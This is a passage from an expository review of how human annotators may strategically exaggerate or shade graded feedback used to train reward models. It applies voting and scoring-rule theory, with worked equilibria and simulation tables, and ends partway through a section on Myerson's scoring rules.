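# Strategic misreporting of graded human feedback: scoring rules, equilibrium and incentive design

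## Graded feedback and the reasons to misreport it

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots hire people to judge the systems' outputs, then train the systems on those judgements. Many of the judgements are grades, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for one answer, or a note that one answer is "slightly" or "much" better than another. Strategic misreporting is giving a grade that differs from one's real opinion in order to influence the outcome. For example, someone who mildly prefers an answer may call it much better, knowing that the stronger grade counts for more. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same behaviour in elections and auctions, and some machine learning researchers now apply their results to training AI systems.

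### How a judgement reaches the model

The training method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how good people would find it. Finally, they have the language model produce new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy.

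An annotator, a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, influences the policy indirectly, through the reward model. This model is usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person picks one over the other. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the judgements without a separate reward model, but the annotator's incentives stay much the same.

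Annotators disagree, so training a single reward model requires some way of combining their judgements. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting one model to everyone's judgements already aggregates their preferences, in a way that is opaque and possibly flawed. They argued that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. On this view, fitting the model is a kind of election, and voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinions.

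### The scales in use

An annotator may rate a single answer, for instance from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), or compare answers and say how large the gap is. Comparisons are more common, according to Lambert, whose textbook example has five levels with a tie in the middle. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight levels, which left no middle level for a tie.

Recent datasets collect graded feedback in different ways. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 samples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six levels: "much better", "better" and "slightly better" in each direction. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes annotators comparing several candidate answers on a five-level scale. MultiPref, a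 dataset used in the *ResponseRank* (2025) experiments, records the strength of each preference and has four annotators per comparison, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

An annotator can gain from exaggerating only if the strength of the grade is used. Anthropic's researchers reduced their eight levels to a choice of A or B before training the reward model, so "much better" and "slightly better" became the same label. Lambert notes that other teams do this too. Wang and colleagues used the strengths. They collected three to five grades per sample, kept the three closest together, and rounded their average. With only three annotators, grades of 1, 1 and 2 produce a result of 1. If one of the annotators who believes the grade should be 1 reports 3 instead, the result is 2.

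### Why intensity matters

Developers who discard the strengths of preferences avoid this problem, but a weak majority preference can then override a strong minority one. Suppose a panel, the group of annotators whose judgements a developer combines, has five members. Three of them prefer answer A by 1 point and two prefer answer B by 4 points. A majority vote picks A, although adding the points gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 8. Picking A leaves two people worse off by 4 points each to spare three people a loss of 1 point each.

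Now suppose that the scale stops at 4 and the supporters of A know how the others feel. If one of them reports a 4, A's total rises to 6, still below B's 8. If two of them do, A wins by 9 to 8. So no single supporter of A is pivotal, meaning able to change the result by changing her own report, but any two of them can change it together. The supporters of B already report 4, so they cannot raise their reports in response. If all five report a 4, the totals are 12 and 8, and the developer learns only what a majority vote would have shown.

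Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, used similar arithmetic to argue for intensity, but across prompts rather than people. In their example, one model wins on two prompts by 0.2 each, through better style, and loses on a third by 100, because it gives dangerous medical advice. It is ahead two to one if only wins are counted. They proved that no algorithm that uses only which answer won can always find the model a developer likes best, and they collected intensities by asking annotators how much they would pay for an improvement. Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, studied the problem across people. Their voters rank the options and can mark where they prefer one option "much more" than the next. Voting rules that ignore the marks can lose a good deal of total welfare, although these are worst-case results and so are weak evidence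 about a typical panel.

A total of 8 against 3 is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for everyone, and verbal scales don't guarantee that. In the Nvidia data, grades from one vendor's annotators cluster around "better" in either direction, while grades from the other vendor's cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, though they also allow that the other vendor's prompts were easier. Some of the apparent strength of preference may therefore reflect a vendor's grading conventions.

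### Private intensity and honest equilibria

Theorists often sidestep the question of units by normalising. With three options, they give an annotator's favourite a utility of 1, her least favourite 0, and the one in between some number *u* between 0 and 1. The number has a concrete meaning: she would be indifferent between getting the middle option for certain and a gamble that yields her favourite with probability *u* and her least favourite otherwise. At *u* = 0.9 the middle option is nearly as good as the best. Her *u* is private. She knows it, and the other annotators have only a guess, which the theory represents as a probability distribution. (Kahng and colleagues use another convention, under which each voter's utilities add up to 1.)

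Normalising removes differences in intensity between people. With two options, everybody's utilities become 1 and 0, so the difference between the mild supporters of A and the passionate supporters of B disappears. "Intensity" can refer to a comparison between people or to a comparison between options by one person. The number *u* captures only the second, which is the one that matters for predicting behaviour, because an annotator deciding what to report weighs her own options against each other, not her feelings against a neighbour's.

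An annotator's strategy specifies the grade she would report for every *u* she might have. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per annotator, in which no annotator gains on average by changing only her own, given her beliefs about the others' private preferences. Shading is misreporting intensity in order to gain, and exaggeration is shading towards an end of the scale.

Two standards of honesty follow, and they differ in strength. Write $r_i$ for annotator $i$'s report, $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, and $U_i$ for how well the outcome suits her. A method is strategyproof if

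$$U_i(\text{honest}, r_{-i}) \ge U_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

for every report she could make and every combination of reports from the others. It is incentive compatible if the inequality holds in expectation when the others are honest, which makes honesty all round a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

A small example shows the difference between incentive compatibility and strategyproofness. Suppose an annotator earns a bonus whenever her label matches a colleague's, and she considers her own opinion the best available guess at the colleague's. She earns most by being honest if the colleague is honest, but by clicking the left-hand answer if the colleague always does. The bonus is therefore incentive compatible but not strategyproof. Incentive compatibility guarantees only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, and in this example always clicking left is another. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from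 Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the stronger standard, strategyproofness, for RLHF, along with a relaxed version in which an annotator can gain by misreporting, but by no more than a small amount ε.

The term "scoring rule" has different meanings in voting theory and the study of forecasting. In voting theory, a scoring rule adds up the points on the ballots and picks the option with the highest total, as in the A and B example. In forecasting, a proper scoring rule is a formula that pays people according to their forecast and the outcome, so that they maximise their expected pay by stating their true probability.

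### Influence, pay and effort

The motive for misreporting with the most theory behind it is the annotator's wish to influence the model. Conitzer and colleagues give a simple example in which three annotators rate an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will give it a 6. If she reports 3, the average would be 5. If she reports 0, it would be 4, which is closer to the rating she thinks is right. If the median were used instead of the average, she would gain nothing by reporting 0, because the median would be 6 either way.

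They add that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of behaviour. Not knowing the other annotators' views, or the rule itself, may weaken the incentive, but they compare relying on such ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), annotators likewise misreport to pull an average towards their own preferences.

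The median is safe in the example as long as the annotator cares only about the rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that she cares about the final policy, which they think is more realistic, and show that existing RLHF methods are then open to manipulation. In the worst case, one annotator can ruin the result for everyone by overstating her preference about a feature of the answers that actually matters to no one.

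The influence motive is probably weak for someone paid to grade code. More than 6,400 people worked on the Nvidia dataset, perhaps a few dozen samples each, so few of them can have hoped to influence a future model. They had more power over a single sample, because one vote for "neither response is valid" was enough to remove it. The motive should be stronger on small panels and on subjects people care about. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to seek feedback from the people whom an AI system will affect, but those people have a stake in the outcome, which should also strengthen the motive. To counter it, a developer can aggregate grades with a rule such as the median, ration strong grades through a limited budget of votes, or charge annotators for the influence they exert.

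Annotators may also misreport to gain pay or standing, and those who do may not care about the model being trained. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. It also cites the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, which it interprets as an attempt to gain more influence over a platform's combined forecast. That interpretation is doubtful, since forecasters might also overstate the chance of rain to avoid complaints when it does rain. In the paper's model, the platform gives each worker a weight and revises it as it learns how accurate the worker has been, so a worker's current standing affects their later influence.

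The direction of the misreport depends on what the employer rewards. If a vendor drops annotators who disagree with their colleagues, the safe choice is to shade grades towards the expected consensus, which is the opposite of exaggerating. The remedy for this motive is to tie annotators' pay, or the weight given to their grades, to accuracy. A better aggregation rule does little by itself, because these annotators are not trying to move the aggregate.

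Saving effort may well be the most common motive for misreporting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who looks carefully at some pairs of answers and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose she looks carefully at 80% of them. On a pair where 90% of people prefer the first answer, she picks it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Her coin flips pull the results for every pair towards an even split, whichever answer people prefer. Liu and colleagues contrast her with the annotators in Hao and Duan's model, who misreport to steer the outcome.

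Careless annotators may not answer at random, though. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes using existing reward models to produce a first ranking for annotators to work from. A careless annotator can accept that ranking unchanged, and the new reward model then learns from the old models' judgments, recorded as human feedback. A strategyproof rule does not help, because it removes the reasons to lie but gives annotators no reason to read the answers. Monitoring and bonuses do give them a reason, and payment for accuracy can too.

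### Tastes and beliefs

A proper scoring rule needs a fact to score a report against, and some graded feedback has none. When an annotator says that one poem is much more charming than another, she reports a taste, which nobody can check. But if she says that Route A was probably congested between 5:20 and 5:40 in the afternoon, she reports a belief about a fact. Hao and Duan use this traffic example, and their mechanism depends on the platform later checking the answers against data from road sensors. They call the worker's report a "preference", but it functions as a probability. According to Liu and colleagues, most preference data has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately prefer different things.

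Many real grades mix the two. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check factual claims on the internet, and told those who graded code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. A single grade of "much better" may therefore reflect both a bug and a matter of layout. MultiPref is easier to work with because its annotators grade truthfulness separately from helpfulness and harmlessness. Instructions make the distinction even less clear, because an annotator who follows a rulebook is reporting what she believes it requires, which an expert could in principle check. But Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

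The grades that developers buy from people are probably shifting towards taste. Developers now train directly on automatic checks where these exist, as in mathematics and some programming, and Wang and colleagues defend human feedback mainly for tasks without such checks, such as writing an engaging story. This shift would leave fewer tasks where developers can pay annotators for accuracy. Such payment can still work when the facts come to light only after the annotator has answered, as with the traffic on Route A.

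## Why averaging or adding grades rewards exaggeration

An annotator who wants to influence a model has to consider how the developer will combine her grade with everyone else's. The developer can average a panel's grades for one answer and use the average as that answer's score, or add up the points each of several answers receives and pick the one with the highest total. If everybody grades every answer, averages and totals rank the answers the same way, so the two cases differ mostly in what the annotator wants. She may care about the score itself and not want it to be too high or too low, or she may care only about which answer wins, and exaggerating can help her in either case.

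### Steering an average

Suppose several annotators grade the same answer and the developer fits a reward model by least squares. The fitted score minimizes the sum of its squared differences from the grades, so it equals their mean. (A real reward model scores many answers with the same parameters, so it only approximates the mean for any one of them.) Suppose also that each annotator has an ideal score in mind and always prefers a mean closer to it.

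Let $n$ be the number of annotators, $b$ one annotator's ideal, and $m$ the average of the other annotators' grades. The grade that puts the overall mean exactly on her ideal is

$$g = b + (n-1)(b-m).$$

To bring the panel's average to her honest grade, an annotator must report that grade plus $n-1$ times the difference between it and her colleagues' average. If the result is off the scale, her best grade is the nearest end. On a panel of five with a scale from 0 to 10, an annotator who thinks an answer deserves an 8, and whose colleagues average 6, would need to report 16, so she reports 10. Reporting 8 is her best reply only if her colleagues already average 8. On a panel of 101, the multiplier is 100, and she reports 10 whenever her colleagues average 7.98 or less.

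She usually doesn't know what her colleagues will report, but this restrains her less than one might expect. If her loss is the squared distance between the mean and her ideal, the same formula holds with her expectation of $m$ in place of $m$, however unsure she is. On a large panel, she mostly needs to guess whether her colleagues' reports will average above or below her ideal.

Now suppose that everyone reasons this way. Five annotators have ideals of 1, 7, 8, 8 and 9, so honest grades would give a mean of 6.6. In equilibrium they report 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, and the mean is 7. To check this, take each annotator in turn, hold the other four grades fixed, and ask what grade would bring the mean to her ideal:

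| Ideal | Total of the other four grades | Grade she would need | Grade she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | −30 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

Nobody can get closer to her ideal by changing only her own grade. A panel could also reach this point without any theory. Suppose the members start with honest grades and take turns revising them. The annotator with an ideal of 9 moves to 10, then the two with ideals of 8 do the same, and the mean rises to 7.6. The annotator with an ideal of 7 now finds the mean too high and cuts her grade to 4. The one with an ideal of 1 drops to 0, which lowers the mean to 6.8, and the annotator at 4 goes up to 5, after which nobody wants to change her grade.

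The annotator whose ideal is 7 gets exactly the result she wants by grading the answer two points below her real opinion. She is shading her grade but not exaggerating it, since she moves towards the middle of the scale to offset colleagues who have moved to the top.

The mean rises by only 0.4 because the misreports partly cancel. The three annotators with ideals of 8, 8 and 9 report the maximum, which adds five points to the total. The annotator with an ideal of 1 reports the minimum, which subtracts one point, and the annotator in between underreports by two points. The total therefore rises by two points, or 0.4 for each of the five annotators.

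The spread of the grades changes more, with the standard deviation rising from 2.9 when everyone is honest to 4.0 in equilibrium. A developer who looked at the individual grades to see how controversial the answer was would find three 10s and a 0, although no one on the panel thinks the answer deserves either grade.

### How far the average can drift

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, worked out what happens on panels of any size, including those where some votes weigh more than others. They were interested in public finance. French firms, for example, must pay a training tax but can choose how to divide it among schools and training programmes, so a school's share is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, which is the kind of extreme vote the theory predicts. But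 a small firm might do this because it only deals with one school, so the example is suggestive at best.

There may be several equilibria with different individual grades, but they all produce the same average. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows how to calculate it. If grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and everyone has equal weight, the average is the median of the $n$ ideals and the fractions $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. In the example, the ideals are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fractions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The median of these nine numbers is 0.7, or 7 on the original scale.

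The equilibrium is also stable against groups, because no set of annotators can all benefit by changing their grades together. A developer who asked annotators to report their ideals honestly and applied the median formula directly would get the same result, and no annotator would have a reason to misreport.

On a large panel the formula becomes simpler. Almost everyone whose ideal is above the equilibrium average reports 1 and almost everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0, so the average equals the share of people who reported 1. If $F(y)$ is the share of annotators with ideals at or below $y$, the equilibrium average $y^*$ solves

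$$y^* = 1 - F(y^*).$$

When ideals are spread evenly over the scale, the solution is one half, the same average that honest grades would give, so exaggeration on the two sides cancels out. Renault and Trannoy assume that voters know each other's preferences, but they report an earlier result of theirs that large groups reach the same average when preferences are private.

Someone who knows only the honest average $\mu$, and not the whole distribution of ideals, can still put limits on the equilibrium average:

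$$1-\sqrt{1-\mu} \;\le\; y^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\mu}.$$

The limits hold because the share of people above a given score can only fall as the score rises. The table converts the limits to a scale from 0 to 10 and adds Renault and Trannoy's benchmark, the maximum distance between the median and the mean of the honest grades.

| Honest mean | Possible strategic means | Possible honest medians |
|---|---|---|
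| 1 | 0.5 to 3.2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 to 5.0 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 2.9 to 7.1 | 0 to 10 |
| 7.5 | 5.0 to 8.7 | 5 to 10 |
| 9 | 6.8 to 9.5 | 8 to 10 |

Renault and Trannoy put the largest possible gap between the strategic and the honest average at about 0.21 of the scale, reached when the honest average is one half, but their own limits allow a slightly larger gap. Suppose ten annotators grade an answer from 0 to 10. Five think it deserves a 0 and five think it deserves a 5, so the honest mean is 2.5. In equilibrium, the second group all report 10, which raises the mean to the 5 they want. The first group can't lower it because they are already reporting 0. The gap is 2.5 points, or a quarter of the scale.

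When opinion is concentrated near one end of the scale, exaggeration generally pulls the average towards the middle. People whose ideals are close to 0 have almost no room to exaggerate, while people with moderate ideals have plenty. The strategic average is therefore above the honest one if ideals thin out steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top, and below it if they thin out from top to bottom. For a developer, the danger is that a very bad answer with a few lukewarm defenders gets a mediocre score instead of a terrible one.

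Averaging works better than taking the median when a panel is divided. If 51 annotators out of 100 want a score of 0 and 49 want a 10, the median is 0 and the average is 4.9. Nobody can exaggerate, because 0 and 10 are the ends of the scale. Renault and Trannoy show that strategic averages have a narrower possible range than medians whenever the honest average lies between a quarter and three quarters of the way up the scale. They also give an example where the honest average meets this condition but averaging does worse than the median. If 60% of voters have ideal scores spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other 40% all want a 4, the honest average is 2.8, the median is about 3.3, and the strategic average is 4.

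A single annotator on a large panel has little to gain from exaggerating. On a panel of 100, raising her grade from 8 to 10 raises the mean by 0.02. The theory predicts that she will exaggerate anyway, because the model includes no penalty for lying, but a mild dislike of lying would be enough to stop her.

### When the highest total wins

Now suppose that a panel grades three answers, A, B and C, and the developer picks the one with the highest total. One annotator likes A best and C least, with utility 1 for A, $u$ for B and 0 for C. She can give each answer any grade from 0 to 1. Giving A less than 1 or C more than 0 can only hurt her, so she only has to decide the grade $s$ for B.

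Her ballot matters only if it changes who wins. A high grade for B helps her if B and C are nearly tied for first place, because B may then beat C, but it hurts her if A and B are nearly tied, because B may then beat A. The grade she gives B therefore depends on how likely she thinks each close race is.

On a large panel, the chance that a grader's ballot changes the winner from B to A is roughly proportional to the gap between the grades she gives them. Suppose that 100 colleagues grade on a scale from 0 to 10, and that she thinks B's total lead over A among them follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 40 points. The chance that B leads by exactly 1 point is about 1.00%, and the chance that B leads by exactly 10 is about 0.97%. Each additional point in favour of A therefore raises her chance of changing the result by almost the same amount.

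Let $p_{AB}$ be the chance, per point of difference on her ballot, of being pivotal between A and B, and define $p_{AC}$ and $p_{BC}$ in the same way. Compared with abstaining, her expected gain is

$$p_{AB}(1-s)(1-u) + p_{AC} + p_{BC}\,s\,u.$$

Each term multiplies the chance of changing the winner by what the change is worth to her. With A against B, for example, her ballot favours A by $1-s$ points, and getting A instead of B is worth $1-u$. Collecting the terms that contain $s$ leaves

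$$s\,[\,p_{BC}\,u - p_{AB}(1-u)\,].$$

This is a straight line in $s$. If the bracket is positive, she gains more with every increase in the grade and should go all the way to 1. If it is negative, she should give B a 0. An intermediate grade is as good as the extremes only if the bracket happens to be exactly zero, which occurs at

$$u = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_{AB}+p_{BC}}.$$

When a close race between A and B is as likely as one between B and C, the threshold is 1/2, so she gives B full marks if B is more than half as good as A on her own scale, and zero otherwise. When a close race between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, the threshold rises to 2/3.

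An annotator with $u = 0.6$ would honestly give B a 0.6. If the races are equally likely, she should report 1. If an A–B race is twice as likely, she should report 0, even though her opinion of B hasn't changed. A developer who uses her grade to measure how good B is will therefore partly be measuring her forecast of the other grades.

When a developer chooses between only two answers by adding up the reported strengths, there is no threshold. An annotator's gain is the chance of being pivotal, multiplied by the gap she reports and by the strength of her preference. She maximises this gain by reporting the largest gap on the scale, however slight her preference, so she should never use "slightly better".

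An honest annotator on such a panel gives up some of her influence. With $u = 0.6$ and equally likely races, the bracket equals 0.2 times the common pivotal chance. She gets all of this by reporting 1 but only 60% by reporting 0.6. Honest grades count for less when others exaggerate, and the total shifts towards the annotators who care more about winning than about accuracy.

The strength of a voter's preference matters even less if some close races are much more likely than others. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, studied approval voting, in which voters give each candidate either one point or none. He assumed that each vote has a small, independent chance of getting lost in the count, so no result is completely certain. With enough voters and no tied scores, a close race involving the expected winner is then far more likely than one between two lower-ranked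 candidates. A rational voter therefore approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner and rejects every candidate she likes less. She approves the expected winner only if she prefers it to its closest rival.

This rule does not depend on $u$. The annotator who ranks A above B above C gives B a 0 if she expects A to win and a 1 if she expects C to win, whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. If she expects B to win, her grade for B depends on which of the other two she expects to come second. Laslier admits that basing votes on something as rare as a near-tie may seem unrealistic. He replies that the rule is easy to follow, since a voter only has to guess which two candidates will lead, and that it resembles the step-by-step elimination psychologists have described in ordinary choices.

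Laslier also proves that if one candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, that candidate wins. This result suits anyone who wants majority rule, but it means that strategic voting has discarded the strengths of preference that the developer set out to collect.

### Why finer scales add nothing on a large panel

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that under certain assumptions, adding more grade levels to recover some of the lost information does not change which options can win.

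Their theorem concerns scoring rules. Each rule is defined by the set of ballots it allows, and a ballot is one person's list of grades for all the options. A ballot that gives every option the same grade has no effect. Any other ballot is extremal if it cannot be written as a weighted average of other allowed ballots. For example, if three answers are each graded 0, 1 or 2, the ballot (2, 1, 0) is not extremal because it is halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which are both extremal.

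The theorem applies after a constant is subtracted from each ballot to make its lowest grade 0. If one rule's extremal ballots are then a fixed multiple of another's, the two rules are strategically equivalent in large elections. Every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about which races are close.

The proof relies on the previous calculation, in which a voter's expected gain is linear in her grades. The ballot (2, 1, 0) is therefore worth exactly the average of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). If (2, 1, 0) is a best reply, those two extremal ballots must be equally good, or she would switch to the better one. If half of a group of voters who all cast (2, 1, 0) switch to (2, 0, 0) and the other half switch to (2, 2, 0), every option's total stays the same. Beliefs about close races therefore stay the same too, and nobody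 has a new reason to change her vote. Repeating this for every group leaves an equilibrium in which everyone uses extremal ballots and the same options win. Multiplying all the grades by 5 or 50 also changes nothing, because it raises all the totals in the same proportion.

An annotator who grades three answers can cast 125 different ballots on a five-level scale and 1,331 on an eleven-level scale. Both scales have the same six extremal ballots, which give full marks to one or two answers and 0 to the rest. These are also the six useful ballots under approval voting, so for strategic annotators, a scale from 0 to 10 is equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down on each answer. Similarly, when each voter divides a fixed number of points among the options, the extremal ballots put all the points on one option. For strategic voters, that rule is equivalent to an ordinary election with one vote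 per person.

Changing the extremal ballots can change who wins. Letting people approve several options instead of only one adds extremal ballots, and changing the points that a ballot must give to a middle option alters them. For rules that fix the points for each rank, Núñez and Laslier show that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But as long as there is a maximum grade, a developer who keeps adding levels and combinations ends up with a rule equivalent to approval voting.

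The theorem rests on a model of large elections that the economists Roger Myerson and Robert Weber published in 1993. In the model, voters care only about who wins, and they all hold the same beliefs about which races might be close. A voter's chance of changing the winner from one option to another is proportional to the difference between the points she gives them. Voters treat three-way ties as negligible compared with two-way ties, and they believe that an option with a lower expected total is far less likely to tie for first place than one with a higher expected total.

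Some of these assumptions fit annotation badly. Annotators rarely see figures on how a panel is leaning, so they have no obvious source of shared beliefs. If they disagree about which answers are in contention, each should still exaggerate, because the straight line depends only on her own beliefs, but her exaggerations may work against those of annotators who share her tastes. Many annotators also report what they think, and a finer scale collects more information from them. Núñez and Laslier say there is little evidence for or against their theory, and that in the few available experiments voters did not concentrate on the extreme grades.

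### Small panels

The argument for extreme grades fails when a panel has only a few members, because an extra point no longer raises the chance of winning by a fixed amount and may either change nothing or decide the result.

Suppose an annotator has three colleagues, everyone grades from 0 to 10, and she again prefers A to B to C. She gives A a 10 and C a 0. She thinks two situations are equally likely. In the first, her colleagues have given A 20 points, B 24 and C 10. Her 10 points bring A to 30, and A wins as long as she gives B no more than 5. In the second, the colleagues' totals are 5 for A, 25 for B and 28 for C. A cannot win, and B beats C only if she gives B at least 4. Giving B a 4 or 5 therefore gets her the best available result in both situations. If she gave B a 10, B would beat A in the first situation, and if she gave B a 0, C would win in the second.

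The middle grade isn't honest, though. She should give B a 4 or a 5 whether B is almost as good as A or almost as bad as C, because her best grade depends on her colleagues' totals, not on the strength of her preferences.

This example covers only one person's decision. Núñez and Laslier construct a full equilibrium, with seven voters who give 0, 1 or 2 points to each of three options. Three voters give A 2 points and B and C nothing. One gives 2 points to C alone. Another also gives C 2 points but picks B's score at random from 0, 1 and 2. The remaining two voters value B at 6, C at 1 and A at 0, and each gives B 2 points and C 1 point.

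With these ballots, A and C each have 6 points, and B has 4, 5 or 6. If a lottery settles ties, each of the two voters in question has an expected utility of about 1.11. If one of them gave C no points, A would win outright or tie with B, and her expected utility would fall to 1. If she gave C 2 points, C would always win, and her utility would also be 1. Giving C one point is therefore strictly better than either extreme, because it keeps C level with A without ending B's chances. But on a scale where B is worth 2 points to her, C is worth only a third of a point, so even this middle grade overstates how much she likes C.

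The equilibrium depends on exact ties and on a voter who is indifferent between three ballots, so it shows only that middle grades can be optimal on a small panel. Núñez and Laslier expect similar behaviour when voters are unsure of each other's preferences, which is closer to the position of real annotators. In an earlier working paper, *Overstating* (2010), they write that a larger set of grades does not significantly change which options can win, even in small electorates. A developer with a small panel may therefore see more middle grades without getting a noticeably different set of possible winners.

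### How often a group could change the winner

These models describe what strategic voters do, but not how often strategy would change the result. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used simulations to estimate this for eight voting rules, including approval voting and range voting, the scoring rule in which voters can give each candidate any number of points between a minimum and a maximum.

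Each simulated election starts with honest ballots. Under range voting, a voter gives her favourite the maximum, her least favourite the minimum, and the others scores in between according to how much she likes them. Under approval voting, she approves every candidate she considers better than average. Green-Armytage then takes each losing candidate in turn and has all the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner give their candidate the maximum and everyone else the minimum. If the candidate now wins, the election is open to manipulation.

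He drew preferences from several sources. One was the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. He used more than 21,000 responses from 1968 to 2008 and built imaginary elections from every set of three to six politicians in each presidential election year. Another was a spatial model, which places voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues and assumes that voters prefer the nearest candidates. The table gives the percentage of elections that a group could manipulate, with 99 voters and four issues in the spatial model. For comparison, it includes plurality, where each voter picks one candidate, and instant runoff, where voters rank the candidates and the weakest drop out one by one.

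| Rule | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 6 candidates | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 58.7 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 91.7 |
| Approval | 57.8 | 88.2 | 47.2 | 85.1 |
| Plurality | 28.9 | 69.6 | 21.2 | 73.6 |
| Instant runoff | 3.1 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 18.5 |

Range and approval voting are about equally vulnerable to manipulation with three candidates, and range voting is somewhat more vulnerable with six, so its finer scale gives no protection. Manipulating voters cast the same ballots under both rules, giving the top grade to one candidate and zero to the rest. The differences in vulnerability therefore come from the honest ballots, both those the manipulators would otherwise have cast and those cast by the other voters.

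Green-Armytage also tested a simpler strategy, in which the group raises its candidate to the maximum, lowers the current winner to the minimum, and leaves its other grades alone. This worked in practically every election that a group could manipulate under range voting, but in only about two thirds of those it could manipulate under instant runoff, where the rest required more complicated plans. In the spatial model with three candidates, lowering the winner was enough by itself in 37% of range elections, and raising the challenger was enough in 12%. This is probably because a centrist winner is many voters' second choice, with a middling grade that they can lower, while their favourite already has the maximum.

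A third set of preferences came from a model in which each voter's opinion of each candidate is independent and random. With three candidates, a group could manipulate 61% of nine-voter range elections and 99% of those with 99 voters. These figures are probably a poor guide to real panels, because independent random opinions produce very close elections, in which a small shift can change the winner. In the spatial model, where voters have more in common, the number of voters made only a modest difference.

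All of these percentages count opportunities for strategic voting, calculated on the assumption that the group knows how everyone else will vote and that everyone else stays honest. Green-Armytage leaves open how often voters would use these opportunities and how much harm that would do. On an annotation panel, the winner's supporters could exaggerate too. Annotators who work alone cannot easily form a group, but with range voting they hardly need to, because those who dislike the likely winner and agree on which answer could beat it will arrive at the same extreme grades independently.

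## Scoring rules with two grades for the middle option

An annotator who may give her second choice any grade will often push it to one end of the scale. A developer can prevent this by restricting the available grades. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, studied rules with this restriction for three options, called (A,B)-scoring rules. Each voter gives 1 point to one option, 0 to another, and either $A$ or $B$ points to the remaining one. The organiser fixes $A$ and $B$ beforehand, with $0 \le A \le B \le 1$. If an annotator likes answer X best and answer Z least, she submits $(1, A, 0)$ to express a low opinion of answer Y, or $(1, B, 0)$ to express a high one.

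Four familiar rules belong to the family:

| Rule | A | B | What a voter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | Support one option |
| Borda count | 1/2 | 1/2 | Rank all three |
| Negative voting | 1 | 1 | Oppose one option |
| Approval voting | 0 | 1 | Support one or two options |

Voters can't express intensity under plurality, Borda or negative voting, because $A$ and $B$ are equal. Approval voting lets them express some intensity but loses part of the ranking, since a voter who approves both X and Y hasn't shown which she prefers. If $A$ and $B$ differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1, as with 0.3 and 0.8, every ballot contains a full ranking and a rough indication of intensity.

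With a large panel, a developer loses little by offering only two grades, because a strategic annotator who could choose any grade from 0.3 to 0.8 would choose 0.3 or 0.8 anyway.

### Large electorates

Myerson compared the equilibria of these rules when the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution with a large mean. His voters, like Laslier's, concentrate on the races they expect to be close. He distinguished best-rewarding rules, such as plurality, where a voter has the most effect by raising one option above the rest, from worst-punishing rules, such as negative voting, where she has the most effect by pushing one option below the rest.

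Best-rewarding rules can shut out a good option because voters believe it has no chance. Suppose a third of a panel ranks the answers X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the last third Z, X, Y, so no answer has an advantage. Under plurality, if everyone believes that Z can't win, Z's supporters vote for X, their second choice. X then gets two thirds of the votes, Y one third and Z none, which confirms the belief. Yet two thirds of the panel prefer Z to X. Myerson found that voters can even disregard an option that everyone likes.

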